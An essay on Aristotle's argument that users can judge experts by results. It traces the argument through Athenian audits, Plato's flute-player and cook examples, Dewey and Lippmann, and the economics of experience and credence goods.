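# Aristotle's user argument: can people without expertise judge experts by their results?

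## What did Aristotle argue, and what objection was he answering?

The user argument is a short passage (1282a17–23) in Aristotle's *Politics*, a treatise on cities and their constitutions from the fourth century BCE. Aristotle argues that in some arts, people who use a product but could not make it themselves judge it as well as its maker does, or better. By an art (*technē* in Greek), he means a teachable body of skill with its own product, such as medicine, building or cookery. He uses the argument to defend the practice of ordinary citizens choosing their officials and examining them afterwards.

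The problem extends well beyond Greek politics, because most people depend on doctors, builders and treasurers whose reasoning they cannot follow. One response is outcome-based evaluation, which means judging experts by the results of their work rather than by their credentials, methods or reasons. Aristotle's lines are an early and very brief defence of this approach.

### Which powers should ordinary citizens have?

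Aristotle opens the eleventh chapter of the third book by asking whether the many or the few best people should be supreme in a city. He then turns to the more practical question of how much power should go to the mass of free citizens, who are not rich and have no special merit. If such people hold the great offices, he argues, their folly will lead them into mistakes and their dishonesty into crimes. But if the city shuts them out, it will be full of enemies, since many of its people will be poor and without any share in office. He therefore proposes to let them deliberate and judge. He says that Solon, the Athenian lawgiver of the early sixth century BCE, did this by letting the people elect officials and call them to account, but not hold office singly. The word "singly" is important because Aristotle thinks that an ordinary man judges badly alone but well enough in an assembly or on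 a jury.

In an earlier book of the *Politics*, Aristotle treats electing and auditing officials as the minimum powers the people needed, without which they would have been slaves and enemies of the other citizens. The officials still had to come from the propertied classes. It is less certain that Solon really arranged things this way. Lockwood, in *In Praise of Solon*, cites the historian Mogens Hansen's caution that only the *Politics* and the orator Isocrates credit Solon with giving the people both powers. According to the *Athenian Constitution*, a history that scholars generally attribute to Aristotle's school, Solon's officials were drawn by lot from candidates the tribes had put forward. This doubt does little to weaken Aristotle's argument, which defends the arrangement regardless of who invented it.

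### How an audit worked

Lane (2024), in *Democracy*, argues that holding leaders to account was central to both ancient democracy and modern representative government, though modern readers tend to picture the ancient kind as direct rule by a crowd. The Athenians held officials to account through an audit, or *euthyna* (literally "straightening"). According to Lane (2023), in *Plato and the Idea of Political Office*, fourth-century law required an audit of every official at the end of every term, which was typically a year. Until he passed it, an official could not legally set out on a journey, transfer his property or even make a votive offering to a god. Penalties for those whom the courts found guilty ranged from fines to exile and death.

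The first stage dealt with money. According to the *Athenian Constitution*, ten auditors chosen by lot, with ten assistants, collected the accounts of everyone who had held office and brought them before a jury court. An official convicted of embezzling or taking bribes paid ten times the sum involved. For unfair dealing, he paid the sum assessed, or double if he paid late.

The second stage was open to complaints of any kind. According to the same work, for three days after an official had passed the court, anyone could bring a charge to an examiner, who sat during market hours opposite the statue of his tribe's hero. The accuser wrote on a whitened tablet his own name, the official's name, the offence and the penalty he thought fitting. If the examiner considered the charge proved, he referred a private complaint to the judges who handled the tribe's cases, while a public one could send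 the official back before a jury, whose decision was final. A separate board, which the Council drew from its own members, also audited accounts in each period of the official year.

For most officials, this was when fellow citizens judged how they had done the job. By Lane's figures, Athens had about 700 executive offices and filled about 600 of them by lot. It held elections only for the other 100 or so, which were all the military offices and some of the highest financial ones. Everyone faced a scrutiny before taking up a post, but it concerned civic standing, such as whether he had paid his taxes, and not skill.

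Two features of the audit complicate its use as an example of judging by results. First, much of it was bookkeeping. An auditor who finds that money is missing learns something important about a road commissioner without looking at a single road. The complaints stage is closer to what Aristotle needs, because there a citizen could object to something the official had actually done to him or to the city. Second, the judges answered to nobody. Hoekstra (2016), in *Athenian democracy and popular tyranny*, quotes a speech in the historian Thucydides in which Diodotus complains to the assembly, in 427 BCE, that its advisers are accountable while those who listen and vote are not. Lane (2019), in *The Idea of Accountable Office in Ancient Greece and Beyond*, notes that officials in oligarchies also had to give accounts, but that Athens stood out for how much say the people as a whole had in deciding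 what counted as misuse of office.

### The objection from the doctor

Aristotle then considers an objection that he takes seriously. It holds that only another doctor, who could have healed the patient himself, can judge whether a doctor treated a patient correctly. Doctors should therefore answer to doctors, and members of any other profession to their peers. Aristotle extends the objection from auditing officials to electing them. People who know geometry will choose a geometer rightly, and people who know how to steer will choose a pilot rightly. The objector allows that laymen may have some ability to choose in certain occupations, but says they will not choose better than those who know. If this objection is right, the many should have neither of the powers that Aristotle has just approved, electing officials and auditing them.

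The assumption underneath is that judging a piece of work takes the same skill as doing it. Aristotle gives three replies.

Aristotle first replies that the word "physician" covers the ordinary practitioner, the physician of a higher class, and the educated person who has studied medicine. People allow this educated layman to judge just as much as they allow the professionals. The reply usefully separates judging from practising, but it still ties judging to study. Few of the farmers and rowers on an Athenian jury had studied generalship or public finance, so this reply alone would leave the audit to an educated minority.

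Aristotle's next reply recalls the summation argument from the start of the chapter. He argues that many people, none of them outstanding, may be better together than a few good ones, just as a feast to which many contribute is better than a dinner one person pays for. Each has some share of virtue and good sense, and when they meet they become something like one man with many feet, hands and senses. For the same reason, the many judge music and poetry better than one man does, because different listeners grasp different parts and together they grasp the whole. Aristotle limits the argument to a people who are "not utterly degraded". He admits that it cannot hold for every crowd, because the same reasoning would then apply to animals.

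He adds the user argument only after this. The products of some arts, he says, are judged "not solely, or best, by the artists themselves", because people without the art can recognise those products too. The builder is not the only one who knows about a house, and its user, the master of the household, will judge it even better than the builder. Similarly, a pilot will judge a rudder better than the carpenter who made it, and a guest will judge a feast better than the cook.

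The chapter describes two feasts, which are easy to confuse. In the summation argument, the citizens bring the food to a shared dinner, and the meal is good because many people contribute. In the user argument, someone else cooks, and a single guest can tell by eating that the food is bad. (In William Ellis's older translation of the *Politics*, the judge of this second dinner is the person who gives it. The Greek word, *daitymōn*, ordinarily means a diner or guest, and either way the judge is not the cook.) The user argument therefore doesn't depend on people pooling what they have, as the summation argument does, and would work for a single householder who had never served on a jury.

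### The argument step by step

Written out with its missing pieces supplied, the user argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Some arts have products that people without the art can recognise.
2. In such an art, the user of a product judges it as well as its maker does, or better.
3. Governing is one of these arts.
4. The citizens are the users of what officials produce.
5. So the citizens judge the work of officials as well as the officials do, or better.
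6. People who can judge work that well are fit to call its maker to account.
7. So the citizens are fit to audit their officials.

Aristotle states the first two claims and supports them with the examples of the house, the rudder and the feast. His political conclusion also depends on governing being an art with a recognisable product, but he never argues for this and leaves the reader to supply it. Right after the example of the guest and the cook, he says that the difficulty now seems sufficiently answered and turns to another.

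It is not safe to assume that government produces something citizens can judge, least of all for Aristotle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Political Theory* explains that he divides the sciences by their aims: contemplative sciences seek knowledge for its own sake, productive sciences make useful or beautiful objects, and practical sciences aim at good action. He puts politics among the practical sciences. A cook produces a dinner and a carpenter produces a rudder. Some officials may also leave results to inspect, such as a treasurer's solvent treasury or a general's won or lost battle. It is much harder to identify what citizens should inspect when they judge the city's government as a whole. They may also disagree about whether it turned out well, since Aristotle reports that rich and poor hold rival conceptions of justice.

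Even when a craft has an obvious product, judging the product takes more than recognising it. Anyone can recognise a house, but Aristotle also claims that the householder judges it better than the builder does. This is presumably because living in a house reveals things such as which room is cold in winter. Aristotle does not spell this out, but without some such reason, only his examples support the claim.

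The householder and the guest in Aristotle's examples are laymen, but the pilot is an expert, though in a different art from the carpenter's. He can tell a good rudder from a bad one because he knows how to steer, and a passenger on the same voyage could not. Plato had used a very similar case, in which a flute-player instructs the flute-maker. A few lines earlier, Aristotle's own objector had said that only those who can steer are fit to choose a pilot. If the citizen is like the guest, the conclusion follows for everybody, but only if government is as easy to judge as a dinner. If he is like the pilot, he needs a skill of his own in the use of government, and the objection about expertise then applies to that skill. Aristotle wants to defend people without personal merit, so he needs the citizen to be like the householder and the guest.

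The conclusion above mentions only the audit, but Aristotle wants elections as well, and it is hard to see how the user argument supports them. The guest judges a feast after eating it, whereas electors have to judge how well a candidate will do before he has done the work. The candidate's fellow experts, who have watched him work and know what his methods usually lead to, may well be better placed to predict that. Voters can draw on a candidate's results if he has held the post before, but the typical features of democracies that Lockwood lists from the *Politics* include a rule that nobody except a general may hold the same office twice. Under such a rule, voters could use past results to decide whether to re-elect a general, but they could judge nearly everyone else's results only through an audit. The user argument therefore leaves the objector's examples of geometers and pilots, which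 were meant to challenge elections, largely unanswered, and Aristotle has to rely on the crowd's combined judgement to deal with them.

### Aristotle's own doubts

Two other passages cast doubt on the idea that outsiders can judge. Near the end of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (X.9, 1181a), Aristotle says that people with experience in a field judge its works rightly and understand how they come about, while people without experience must be content with seeing whether the work is well or badly made, "as in the case of painting".

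That is a concession of a sort, since a juror at an audit has to say roughly whether the official did "well" or "badly", and he can do so without knowing how the official should have proceeded. But it is much weaker than the claim that the user judges *better* than the maker. The two passages are consistent only if living in a house counts as a kind of experience with houses, and Aristotle does not say whether it does.

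Aristotle's next remark is more awkward for the user argument. He writes that laws are "as it were" the works of the political art, and that people who read through collections of laws without a practised faculty will not judge them rightly, except by a lucky natural gift. Laws could be the missing product of government, but laymen judge them badly. A defender of the user argument can reply that reading a law code is like looking over a builder's drawings, whereas the citizen who audits an official has lived in the building. This reply saves the argument by treating life under the law, rather than the law itself, as the product. But life under the law is a much vaguer thing to inspect, and many causes besides the official shape it.

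The other passage is about music. In the last book of the *Politics* (VIII.6, 1340b), Aristotle asks whether children should learn to sing and play. He answers that they should, because people who do not perform can hardly become good judges of performance. They may give up playing when they are older, but the early practice teaches them to enjoy the right things. He had put the opposite case in the preceding chapter. If music is for amusement, people can enjoy hearing others play, as the Persian and Median kings do. If they had to learn music for that purpose, they would by the same reasoning have to learn cookery, "which is absurd". Even if music forms the character, people could learn to judge it by listening, like the Spartans, who are said to tell good melodies from bad without learning music.

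Aristotle's conclusion about performers concerns music, and he does not extend it to the guest and the cook. He may think that judging music differs from judging a dinner, and the same book suggests why. He says there that music is not useful in the way that reading and writing are, but belongs to the good use of leisure. A rudder has a job, and anyone on board can tell that it has failed if the ship will not turn. A melody has no such job, so an untrained listener can judge it only by his own pleasure, which Aristotle thinks even children and some animals can get from the common sort of music. This is a reconstruction, and it is hard to reconcile with his earlier remark that the many are the better judges of music and poetry. Perhaps he assumes there that the audience had a musical education. In that case they are educated laymen, and the remark rests on the first of his three replies. Applied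 to politics, the comparison forces an uncomfortable choice between judging a government by whether it pleases its citizens and judging it by whether it does its job. These are not obviously the same, and the user argument is about the second.

### How scholars weigh it

Modern scholarship has concentrated on the summation argument, in the passage on the many and the few. Waldron (1999), in *Aristotle's multitude*, says he will exaggerate the passage's importance, perhaps far beyond what Aristotle intended, because it helps explain other themes. Hatzistavrou (2021), in *Aristotle on the Authority of the Many*, agrees that this passage has received the most attention and devotes his whole article to it. Much of the debate concerns the shared dinner. Waldron and Josiah Ober read it as a potluck, where the variety of dishes makes the meal better. Lane, whose chapter *Claims to rule* (2013) Hatzistavrou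 discusses at length, thinks the point is that many contributors can together pay for more. Hatzistavrou favors the variety reading because Aristotle also describes listeners who each judge a different part of a poem.

Even work on the audit does not rely on the user argument. Lockwood regards the election and audit of officials as Aristotle's preferred solution to the problem of popular participation, and he derives Aristotle's praise of the audit from the superiority of collective judgement, without appealing to the householder or the guest. He also quotes two verdicts that do not depend on the user argument. Lane, in a 2016 chapter, holds that the people can safely be supreme over officials by controlling the most important of them through election and inspection. Malcolm Schofield's more generous verdict, from 2012, is that Aristotle is a democrat of a kind for whom John Stuart Mill might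 have felt some affinity.

The text gives good reason to emphasise the summation argument. Aristotle introduces the user argument with a "moreover" and gives it only a few lines. He then asks why inferior people should have authority over matters as important as elections and audits, and answers by returning to the collective body: the power lies with the court, the council or the assembly, and each member is only a part of it. Yet the summation argument may fit the audit less well than its popularity suggests. Hatzistavrou argues that the multitude it praises is a body of citizen-soldiers with real military excellence, while the people to whom Solon gave election and audit were mostly poor. He also notes that, between the two arguments, Aristotle compares the judgement of the many to impure food, which becomes wholesome when mixed with a little pure food. If the crowd's judgement needs mixing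 with that of better citizens, the crowd is not superior to them on its own.

If Hatzistavrou is right, the argument scholars have studied most does not straightforwardly apply to the people whose powers Aristotle was defending. The user argument avoids this problem, because a guest can tell that a meal is bad without having any particular virtue or judging as part of a group.

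## Why does Plato say that the user knows and the maker only believes?

The idea that users are good judges of what makers make is older than Aristotle. He spent about twenty years at Plato's school, and the idea appears several times in Plato's dialogues, once with the example of a pilot and a rudder. But Plato has trained users in mind, and he draws no democratic conclusion from the idea. His fullest version is in the tenth book of the *Republic* (601c–602b), a dialogue about justice in which Plato's teacher Socrates does most of the talking.

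### The flute-player and the flute-maker

The passage is part of an attack on poetry, in which Socrates wants to show that painters and poets do not understand what they imitate. Janaway (1995), in *Against Mimetic Poetry*, calls this the "user/maker" argument and separates it from an earlier one, in which Socrates compares the poet to a painter who can paint a convincing cobbler while knowing nothing about shoes. Socrates ranks users above makers only as a step towards his conclusion about imitators, which may be why he spends so little time defending the ranking.

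Plato starts with the example of reins and a bit. A painter can paint them, and a cobbler and a smith can make them, but Socrates says that only the horseman knows what they should be like, because he understands how to use them. Socrates then generalises that for everything there is an art that uses it, an art that makes it and an art that imitates it.

His reason is a claim about what makes things good. The excellence, beauty and rightness of any implement, living thing or action depend solely on the use for which someone made it or nature fitted it. A bit is good if a rider can control a horse with it, however plain the metalwork. From this Socrates infers that the user has the most experience of the thing and must report to the maker how it performs. The flute-player tells the flute-maker which flutes play well and orders the kind he wants, and the flute-maker obeys. (The Greek instrument,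 the *aulos*, was really a reed pipe.)

Socrates concludes that the player knows whether a flute is good or bad. The maker has correct belief, which he gets by keeping company with someone who knows and having to listen to him. The imitator has neither knowledge nor correct belief, and will paint whatever looks beautiful to "the ignorant multitude".

So ordinary people do appear in the passage, but as people the imitator deceives. Moss, in *What Is Imitative Poetry and Why Is It Bad?*, describes this whole part of the dialogue similarly: many people are too foolish to distinguish imitation from reality, so they accept ignorant imitators as experts and guides. Anyone who uses the argument to defend popular judgement is therefore going against Plato's purpose.

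The flute-maker's belief may be just as accurate as the player's knowledge, but he has no grounds of his own for it. If the player tells him that a hole is in the wrong place, he will bore the next flute differently and get it right, but if the player is mistaken, the maker has no way to find out. This assumes that the maker never plays. A real flute-maker would surely try out his flutes, and Fendt, in *How to play the Platonic flute*, points out that a horseman may also work leather, and so be both user and maker at different times. Plato could reply that whatever such a craftsman knows about good flutes, he knows as a player. It is harder to see what Plato could say about a maker who has listened to fifty players and learned things about flutes that no single player knows.

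Xenophon, another of Socrates' followers, tells a story in which the maker understands well how his product is used. Tomin (2016), in *Socrates in Plato's Republic X, in his Cratylus, and in Xenophon's Memorabilia*, compares it with Plato's passage. Socrates visits an armourer called Pistias, who charges more than his rivals although his breastplates are no stronger and cost no more to make. Pistias says that his are better proportioned. Socrates asks how a breastplate for a badly proportioned body can be well proportioned, and Pistias answers that it can if it fits. They agree that a breastplate fits well if it does not chafe the wearer in use.

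The story supports the premise that goodness is relative to use, but it counts against the conclusion that only the user knows, since Pistias already understood that a breastplate that doesn't fit is useless. The wearer also needs no special training to notice that his shoulders are sore. Pistias adds that some customers prefer ornamented and gilded breastplates, which Socrates calls trash if they fit badly. Those customers are users too, but they are choosing by looks, and they might change their minds after wearing the breastplates on a long march.

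### Knowledge or experience?

Scholars disagree about what "knowledge" means in the flute passage. Elsewhere in the *Republic*, Plato connects knowledge with the Forms, the unchanging natures, such as beauty itself, that visible things imperfectly resemble. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Episteme and Techne*, the craft by which his philosophers rule the city depends on knowledge of the Forms. If the flute-player knows flutes in this strict sense, only someone very like a philosopher can be a qualified user. But if he knows them from long practice, a householder might know his house in the same way, and Aristotle's argument needs something close to this practical reading.

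James Adam, whose commentary on the *Republic* Tomin quotes, thought that nothing in the argument gives the word a metaphysical meaning, because Plato often uses it without suggesting the Forms. Adam allowed that, in the light of the *Cratylus* and the *Euthydemus*, the user has something analogous to knowledge of a Form. Tomin accepts the comparison with the *Cratylus* but rejects the one with the *Euthydemus*, because Socrates is looking there for a knowledge that combines making with using, while the flute passage depends on keeping them apart.

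Fendt goes further than Adam. Shortly before the bridle example, Socrates had ranked three beds: the god's (the Form of the bed), the carpenter's and the painter's. In the bridle example, a human rider takes the god's place and Socrates mentions no Form. Fendt concludes that the rider knows by use, perhaps through trial and error. Moss, as Fendt reports, also notices that the Form is missing, but she takes the rider's knowledge to be knowledge of value and suggests that its object is the Form of beauty or excellence. Francisco Gonzalez, whom Fendt also cites, takes a position somewhere between the two. He thinks that use reveals a thing's form, so that people learn what a flute should be by playing one.

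Socrates says that the player has knowledge and the maker has belief about the *same* flute, which favours the practical reading. On one traditional interpretation of the *Republic*, this should be impossible, because knowledge and belief have different objects. *Plato's "Two Worlds" Epistemology* defends that interpretation, but acknowledges that after half a century of widespread criticism it has a reputation as "outrageous". A reader who accepts it must either take "knowledge" loosely in the flute passage or assume a Form that Socrates never mentions. The philosophers' wisdom may also be closer to the flute-player's than it first seems. *Wisdom for the Living* (Yau, 2025) argues that wisdom in the *Republic* is the ability to make good judgements, and is not identical to knowledge of Forms.

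Yet experience alone seems too little. In the *Gorgias*, a dialogue about rhetoric, Socrates refuses to call cookery an art because cooks work only from experience and cannot explain what they do. If experience were enough for knowledge, cooks would have knowledge too. Plato probably means that the flute-player's knowledge is practical but skilled. He has learned to play, can say what a flute has to do, and can tell the maker what to change.

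### What Aristotle kept and what he changed

The other dialogues fit this reading. In Plato's *Cratylus* (390b–d), the weaver judges the carpenter's shuttle, and the steersman supervises the carpenter who makes his rudder. The lawgiver in this dialogue gives things their names, and the user who judges his work is an expert in asking and answering questions. In Plato's *Euthydemus* (288–290), Socrates distinguishes the art of making lyres from the art of playing them, and his young companion Cleinias observes that some speech-writers cannot use the speeches they write.

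Plato's *Phaedrus* (274e) has a different kind of judge, one who speaks on behalf of the users. The Egyptian king Thamus tells Theuth, the inventor of writing, that one man can invent an art but another must judge whether it will help or harm its users, and that Theuth's affection for his invention has misled him about it. Such bias would be a reason to bring in an outside judge even if the maker knew everything.

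Like Plato, Aristotle separates making from judging, and he reuses Plato's example of the rudder. But he makes a more modest claim about makers. Plato's flute-maker has only a belief about his own flutes, borrowed from the player, whereas Aristotle's builder can judge a house, though less well than the person who lives in it. Aristotle also asks less of the user. The guest at his feast only has to say how the dinner turned out, while Plato's flute-player gives the maker orders before the work begins.

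The dinner guest is Aristotle's more radical change. All of Plato's users operate the thing they judge, and operating it takes training. A beginner who gets a squeak from a flute cannot tell whether the flute or his playing is at fault. Once he can play, he can learn something about the flute from the same squeak. Eating a dinner takes no comparable training, so the guest can start judging at once.

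Aristotle's householder is more like Plato's users than he first appears, because the Greek word, *oikonomos*, means someone who manages a household. Managing a household is a skill of a sort, although ordinary people learned it by running their own homes. Of the three examples, only the guest has no skill at all, so the extension of Plato's idea to untrained people depends mostly on him.

Without that extension, the idea only replaces one expert with another. A general could judge an armourer, but the rowers on an Athenian jury would have no standing to judge the general.

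### Who uses a city?

Applying this to politics requires deciding who the user of a city is. The statesman uses it by operating it, as a player does a flute, while the citizen uses it by living in it and benefiting from it, as a householder does a house.

Paul Shorey, in his notes to the *Republic*, cites an objection from the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge, who thought that people who do things for others generally know more about those things than the people they serve. A groom, for example, knows more about horses than his master. This is a good objection if the master merely owns the horse and benefits from the groom's work, but it is weaker against Plato's horseman, who rides the horse and can feel what the bit is doing.

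Plato's own answer is that the statesman is the user. In the *Euthydemus*, Cleinias says that generals who have captured a city hand it over to the politicians because they do not know how to use it, just as quail-hunters hand their birds to quail-keepers. The citizens of the city are thus closer to the quail, which are used, than to the flute-player, who is a user. Socrates then considers the kingly art, which he identifies with the statesman's, as the one art of using what all the others produce. But he reports that when he and Cleinias asked whether this art produced happiness, they ended up in a labyrinth, unable to say what the statesman himself produced. The product of government is similarly missing from Aristotle's argument.

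Aristotle gives the same answer as Plato in *Politics* III.4 (1277b), seven chapters before the user argument. Asking whether a good citizen has the same virtue as a good man, he says that practical wisdom is the one virtue peculiar to rulers, while the virtue of the ruled is only true opinion. He compares the ruled to flute-makers and the ruler to the flute-player who uses what they make. This is the ranking from the *Republic*, with the ruled citizen in the maker's lower position, but in III.11 Aristotle gives citizens the user's higher position.

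Perhaps III.4 and III.11 concern different things. III.4 is about giving and following orders, and a man who obeys a law without fully understanding it resembles a craftsman working to somebody else's specification. The same man can still find out later what the law has done to his livelihood, and judge it as the guest judges the dinner. On this view Aristotle does not contradict himself, but he uses "user" to mean an operator in III.4 and a beneficiary in III.11. The citizen in III.11 then cannot claim the flute-player's authority, because Plato based that authority on skill in playing the flute.

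Another possibility is that citizens at an audit are rulers. At the start of the same book, Aristotle defines a citizen by his share in judging and in office, and he counts jurors and members of the assembly as holding a kind of office without a fixed term. He says it would be ridiculous to deny that those who have the power govern. A jury auditing a treasurer would then have the flute-player's role for the day. This suits the Athenian procedure quite well, but III.4 also requires a ruler to have practical wisdom, and the individual juror in III.11 has no special merit. The wisdom would have to belong to the court as a whole, so the case for the audit would again depend on the summation argument.

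A third reconciliation relies on citizens taking turns at ruling. Aristotle says in III.4 that people learn to rule by obeying, as a cavalry general learns by serving under one, and that a good citizen should be capable of both. Law, in *Is Human Virtue a Civic Virtue?*, understands him to mean that in the best constitution every citizen has the ability both to rule and to be ruled. Law contrasts this with Richard Kraut's narrower view, on which the good citizen who is not also a good man is fit only for minor offices. Athens was not Aristotle's best constitution, but it filled most of its offices by lot, so many of the jurors at an audit may have held one. A former market inspector would know what an inspector could reasonably have done, but he would know it from having held the office, which supports the objector's claim that peers should judge peers.

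None of these gives an untrained citizen the standing of Plato's flute-player. But in III.6 Aristotle says that arts such as medicine and gymnastics aim at the good of the people in their care, and that a helmsman shares in the benefit only because he happens to be aboard. If government is like this, its purpose is the good of the governed, and by Plato's own premise its excellence depends on how well it serves that purpose. Government should then be judged by its effect on citizens' lives. It doesn't follow that citizens are the best judges of that effect, since medicine exists for the sake of patients and the objector still thinks that doctors judge it better.

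### The cook who knows better than the guest

Plato had also compared a guest's judgement of a meal with a cook's, and had Socrates prefer the cook's. In the *Theaetetus* (178d–e), a dialogue about knowledge, Socrates examines the claim of Protagoras, a famous paid teacher, that "man is the measure of all things". On the dialogue's interpretation, Protagoras meant that whatever seems true to a person is true for that person. Socrates tests this with predictions. If a layman expects to catch a fever and a doctor expects that he won't, it would be ridiculous to say that both will turn out right. A wine-grower can predict better than a lyre-player whether a wine will be sweet. And while a banquet is still being prepared, a guest with no training in cookery is a worse judge than the cook of how much pleasure it will give.

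*Plato, Protagoras, and Predictions* (Keeling 2020) argues that the main target is the belief that people are always right about their own future experiences. Protagoras could not hold this belief and also claim to be an expert. By his account, an expert improves how things appear to other people, which requires predicting their experiences better than they can when they disagree with him. Socrates sets aside what is pleasant now or has already been pleasant, and later adds that it is harder, perhaps impossible, to prove anyone wrong about what he feels at the moment.

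The example therefore separates forecasts from verdicts. A defender of Aristotle can accept it and still hold that the guest can judge the dinner, because the guest has already eaten. The example even supports the defender's case, since the cook is forecasting whether the *guest* will enjoy the dinner, and only the guest's enjoyment can prove the cook right. Keeling quotes John Cooper's more general version of this point, that judgements about the future find their validation in some later judgement about the present. Aristotle apparently saw no threat in the argument, as Keeling notes that he mentions it approvingly in his *Metaphysics*.

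But if this answer is right, the guest who judges a finished meal is a poor model for citizens voting on laws, as he already was for electors. Socrates applies the same reasoning to laws, which cities make for future advantage and often get wrong. A citizen voting on a proposed law is like a guest looking at raw ingredients, so expertise should count for more in the assembly than at an audit.

Socrates' last example, persuasion, raises a further difficulty. Protagoras claimed to know better than any layman which speeches would persuade people in court, and Socrates says nobody would have paid his high fees otherwise. Jurors at an audit, unlike a guest tasting the soup, hear speeches from an accuser and a defendant, and a skilled speaker may know in advance what will move them. So even though they judge the official after he has done his work, their verdict may depend more on the speeches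 than on the work.

### The doctor on trial before children

In Plato's more damaging example, from the *Gorgias*, Socrates says that cookery pretends to be medicine by offering pleasant food as if it were best for the body. If children, or men with no more sense than children, had to judge whether a cook or a doctor understood good and bad food, he says, the doctor would starve to death (464d–e).

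Near the end of the dialogue, Socrates predicts that his own trial would be like that of a doctor prosecuted by a cook before a jury of children (521e–522a). The cook would tell the children that the doctor cuts and burns them, starves them and makes them swallow bitter drinks, while the cook gives them all kinds of delicious things. The doctor could truthfully reply that he did it all for their health, but the children would shout him down. Plato's first readers knew that an Athenian jury had condemned Socrates to death in 399 BCE.

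Möbus, in *Socrates on Cookery and Rhetoric*, argues against the common translation of the cook as a pastry-cook. The Greek term refers to someone who prepares *opson*, which was anything eaten with bread, from olives and cheese to fish and meat. If Möbus is right, the prosecutor makes most of an ordinary dinner, not just the dessert, and is much closer to the cook in Aristotle's example. Möbus also finds Socrates less hostile to cooking than he sounds. People need *opson*, and it can do them good if the cook prepares it skilfully and they eat it with care. The harm comes from cooks who serve pleasant food without regard for the eater's good, and from eaters who indulge in it. On this reading, a guest could judge a dinner properly, but he would have to consider more than his enjoyment.

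The distinction between forecasts and verdicts doesn't help here, because the children have been through the treatment and know exactly how it felt. Their mistake is to judge the doctor by how much the treatment hurt, when what pleases them differs from what benefits them.

The best reply for Aristotle's defender comes from the *Republic*. If a thing's excellence depends on its use, and the use of medicine is health, the bitterness of the drink doesn't show whether the doctor is good. A patient who could not walk before the treatment and can walk now has the right kind of result, and he needs no medical training to notice it. Adults fairly often distinguish discomfort from results, for example when they return to a dentist who hurt them. The defender can therefore restrict the user argument to users who know what the product is for and can perceive whether it has worked. Plato would doubt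 that many voters qualify, since he included foolish men as well as children in the doctor's audience, but that is a claim about how people behave, and it needs evidence.

The defender could instead limit the argument to arts whose purpose is mostly pleasure. It would then still apply to the feast, but not to medicine and almost certainly not to government.

Even the better reply works only when the benefit is visible. A doctor who has cured a fever can point to the recovery. But if his harsh diet has prevented an illness that would have come years later, the children have only his word to weigh against the unpleasantness of the treatment. This reverses the positions in the flute passage, because the doctor knows and his patients can at most have a correct belief that they take from him on trust.

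## Which results can people judge without the expert's skill?

Laymen can see a cure but not a prevented illness, so whether they can judge an expert depends partly on the kind of result he produces. Two American writers of the 1920s disagreed about how much the public can judge, and economists later sorted results in a way that makes the disagreement easier to settle.

### The wearer and the spectator

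The best-known modern version of the user argument is probably the philosopher John Dewey's. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he answered people who wanted experts to govern because they thought the masses too ignorant and fickle. Dewey argued that experts who become a separate class lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve. He wrote that the man who wears a shoe "knows best that it pinches and where it pinches", even if the shoemaker is the best judge of how to fix it.

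Dewey concedes more to the expert than Aristotle did. Aristotle thought a householder was a better judge of a house than its builder, while Dewey thought the wearer of a shoe knows best what is wrong with it but the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. The wearer's knowledge is also useless until it reaches the shoemaker. Dewey valued voting largely because the discussion that precedes it brings people's needs and troubles into the open, and he insisted that specialists must be *forced* to take account of them.

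Dewey gave the public a second task, judging how the facts that experts discover bear on common concerns. This is much harder than noticing that a shoe pinches, because it takes a good deal of information to work out, for example, what a report on river pollution means for a town. Dewey admitted that people lacked such information. He hoped they would judge well once they had it, but he thought nobody could tell until inquiry and publicity had replaced secrecy and propaganda.

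Dewey was partly answering the journalist Walter Lippmann, who had given the public a smaller role in *The Phantom Public* (1925). Lippmann compared citizens to theatregoers who arrive in the middle of the third act and leave before the end, staying just long enough to pick out the hero and the villain. He thought they could not judge the merits of a dispute and should go by rough outward signs instead. He took widespread protest or disobedience as a sign that a rule was defective. If one side in a quarrel refused to submit its claim to an inquiry, the public should back the other. At elections, people should support the party in power when things seemed to be going well and the opposition when they seemed to be going badly. Where there were no such signs, Lippmann thought citizens should stay out of the matter.

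Lippmann agreed with Dewey that the people directly involved in an affair know best what the trouble is, but he denied that the public normally consists of such people. In a railway strike, he said, the public may be the farmers whom the railway serves, and in a dispute over farm tariffs it may include the railwaymen. The user argument gives authority only to people who experience the trouble themselves, as Dewey's citizen does, whereas Lippmann's citizen is usually observing someone else's. A farmer whose grain is rotting at the station knows that the railway has let him down, but he can't judge from that whether the strikers' wage claim is fair.

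Shuffelton (2014), in *The Chicago Teachers Strike and Its Public*, applied Dewey's shoe to the 2012 strike, in which two-thirds of parents with children in the city's public schools supported the teachers' union. Many parents and teachers believed that politicians and their expert advisers were changing the schools in ways that did not suit the children. Shuffelton groups parents and teachers together as people who know the schools from experience. But teachers do the work, which makes them more like the shoemaker, while parents are more like the wearer. Parents can notice that a child is miserable or cannot read, but to take a side on hiring practices and standardised tests, they also need a view about what is causing the trouble and what would fix it.

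### Noticing, diagnosing and remedying

The shoe example conflates three acts: noticing that something is wrong, finding the cause and choosing the remedy. Dewey gave the first to the wearer and the third to the shoemaker but left out the second. Knowing where the shoe pinches only locates the pain. The cause may be a narrow shoe, a swollen foot or thicker socks. Even the location can mislead, as when someone having a heart attack feels pain in his arm.

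A user can be very good at noticing a problem but unable to diagnose it or choose a remedy. A tenant who says that his bedroom is damp is almost certainly right. If he blames the roof, he may well be wrong, because damp can also come from a leaking pipe or a blocked vent, and telling these apart requires knowing how houses work. To choose a repair, he also needs to know what each option costs and what else it might damage. When governments ask voters who have noticed high rents to decide on rent control, they invite them to choose a remedy without first diagnosing the cause.

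The wearer can judge the repair as well as report the problem. If the shoe still pinches when they put it back on, the remedy has failed, however good the shoemaker's reasons were. This fits Dewey's wider philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Political Philosophy*, he thought that inquiry starts when people's usual ways of doing things run into trouble, and that it aims at a provisional solution.

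An Athenian audit came at this later stage. But to condemn a road commissioner, a juror had to believe that carts still got stuck in the road and also make the diagnosis that the commissioner was at fault.

A user's complaint is also better evidence than his satisfaction. If a shoe hurts, something is wrong with it, at least for that foot, but a comfortable shoe may still be slowly deforming the toes.

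### One dinner, several kinds of quality

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished qualities that buyers can check before they buy from those they discover only by using the product. Three years later, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added "credence" qualities, which buyers cannot judge even after use. A credence good is a product or service whose important qualities are of this kind. One example Darby and Karni gave was having an appendix removed. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the organ was diseased, so he never learns from his own experience whether he needed the operation.

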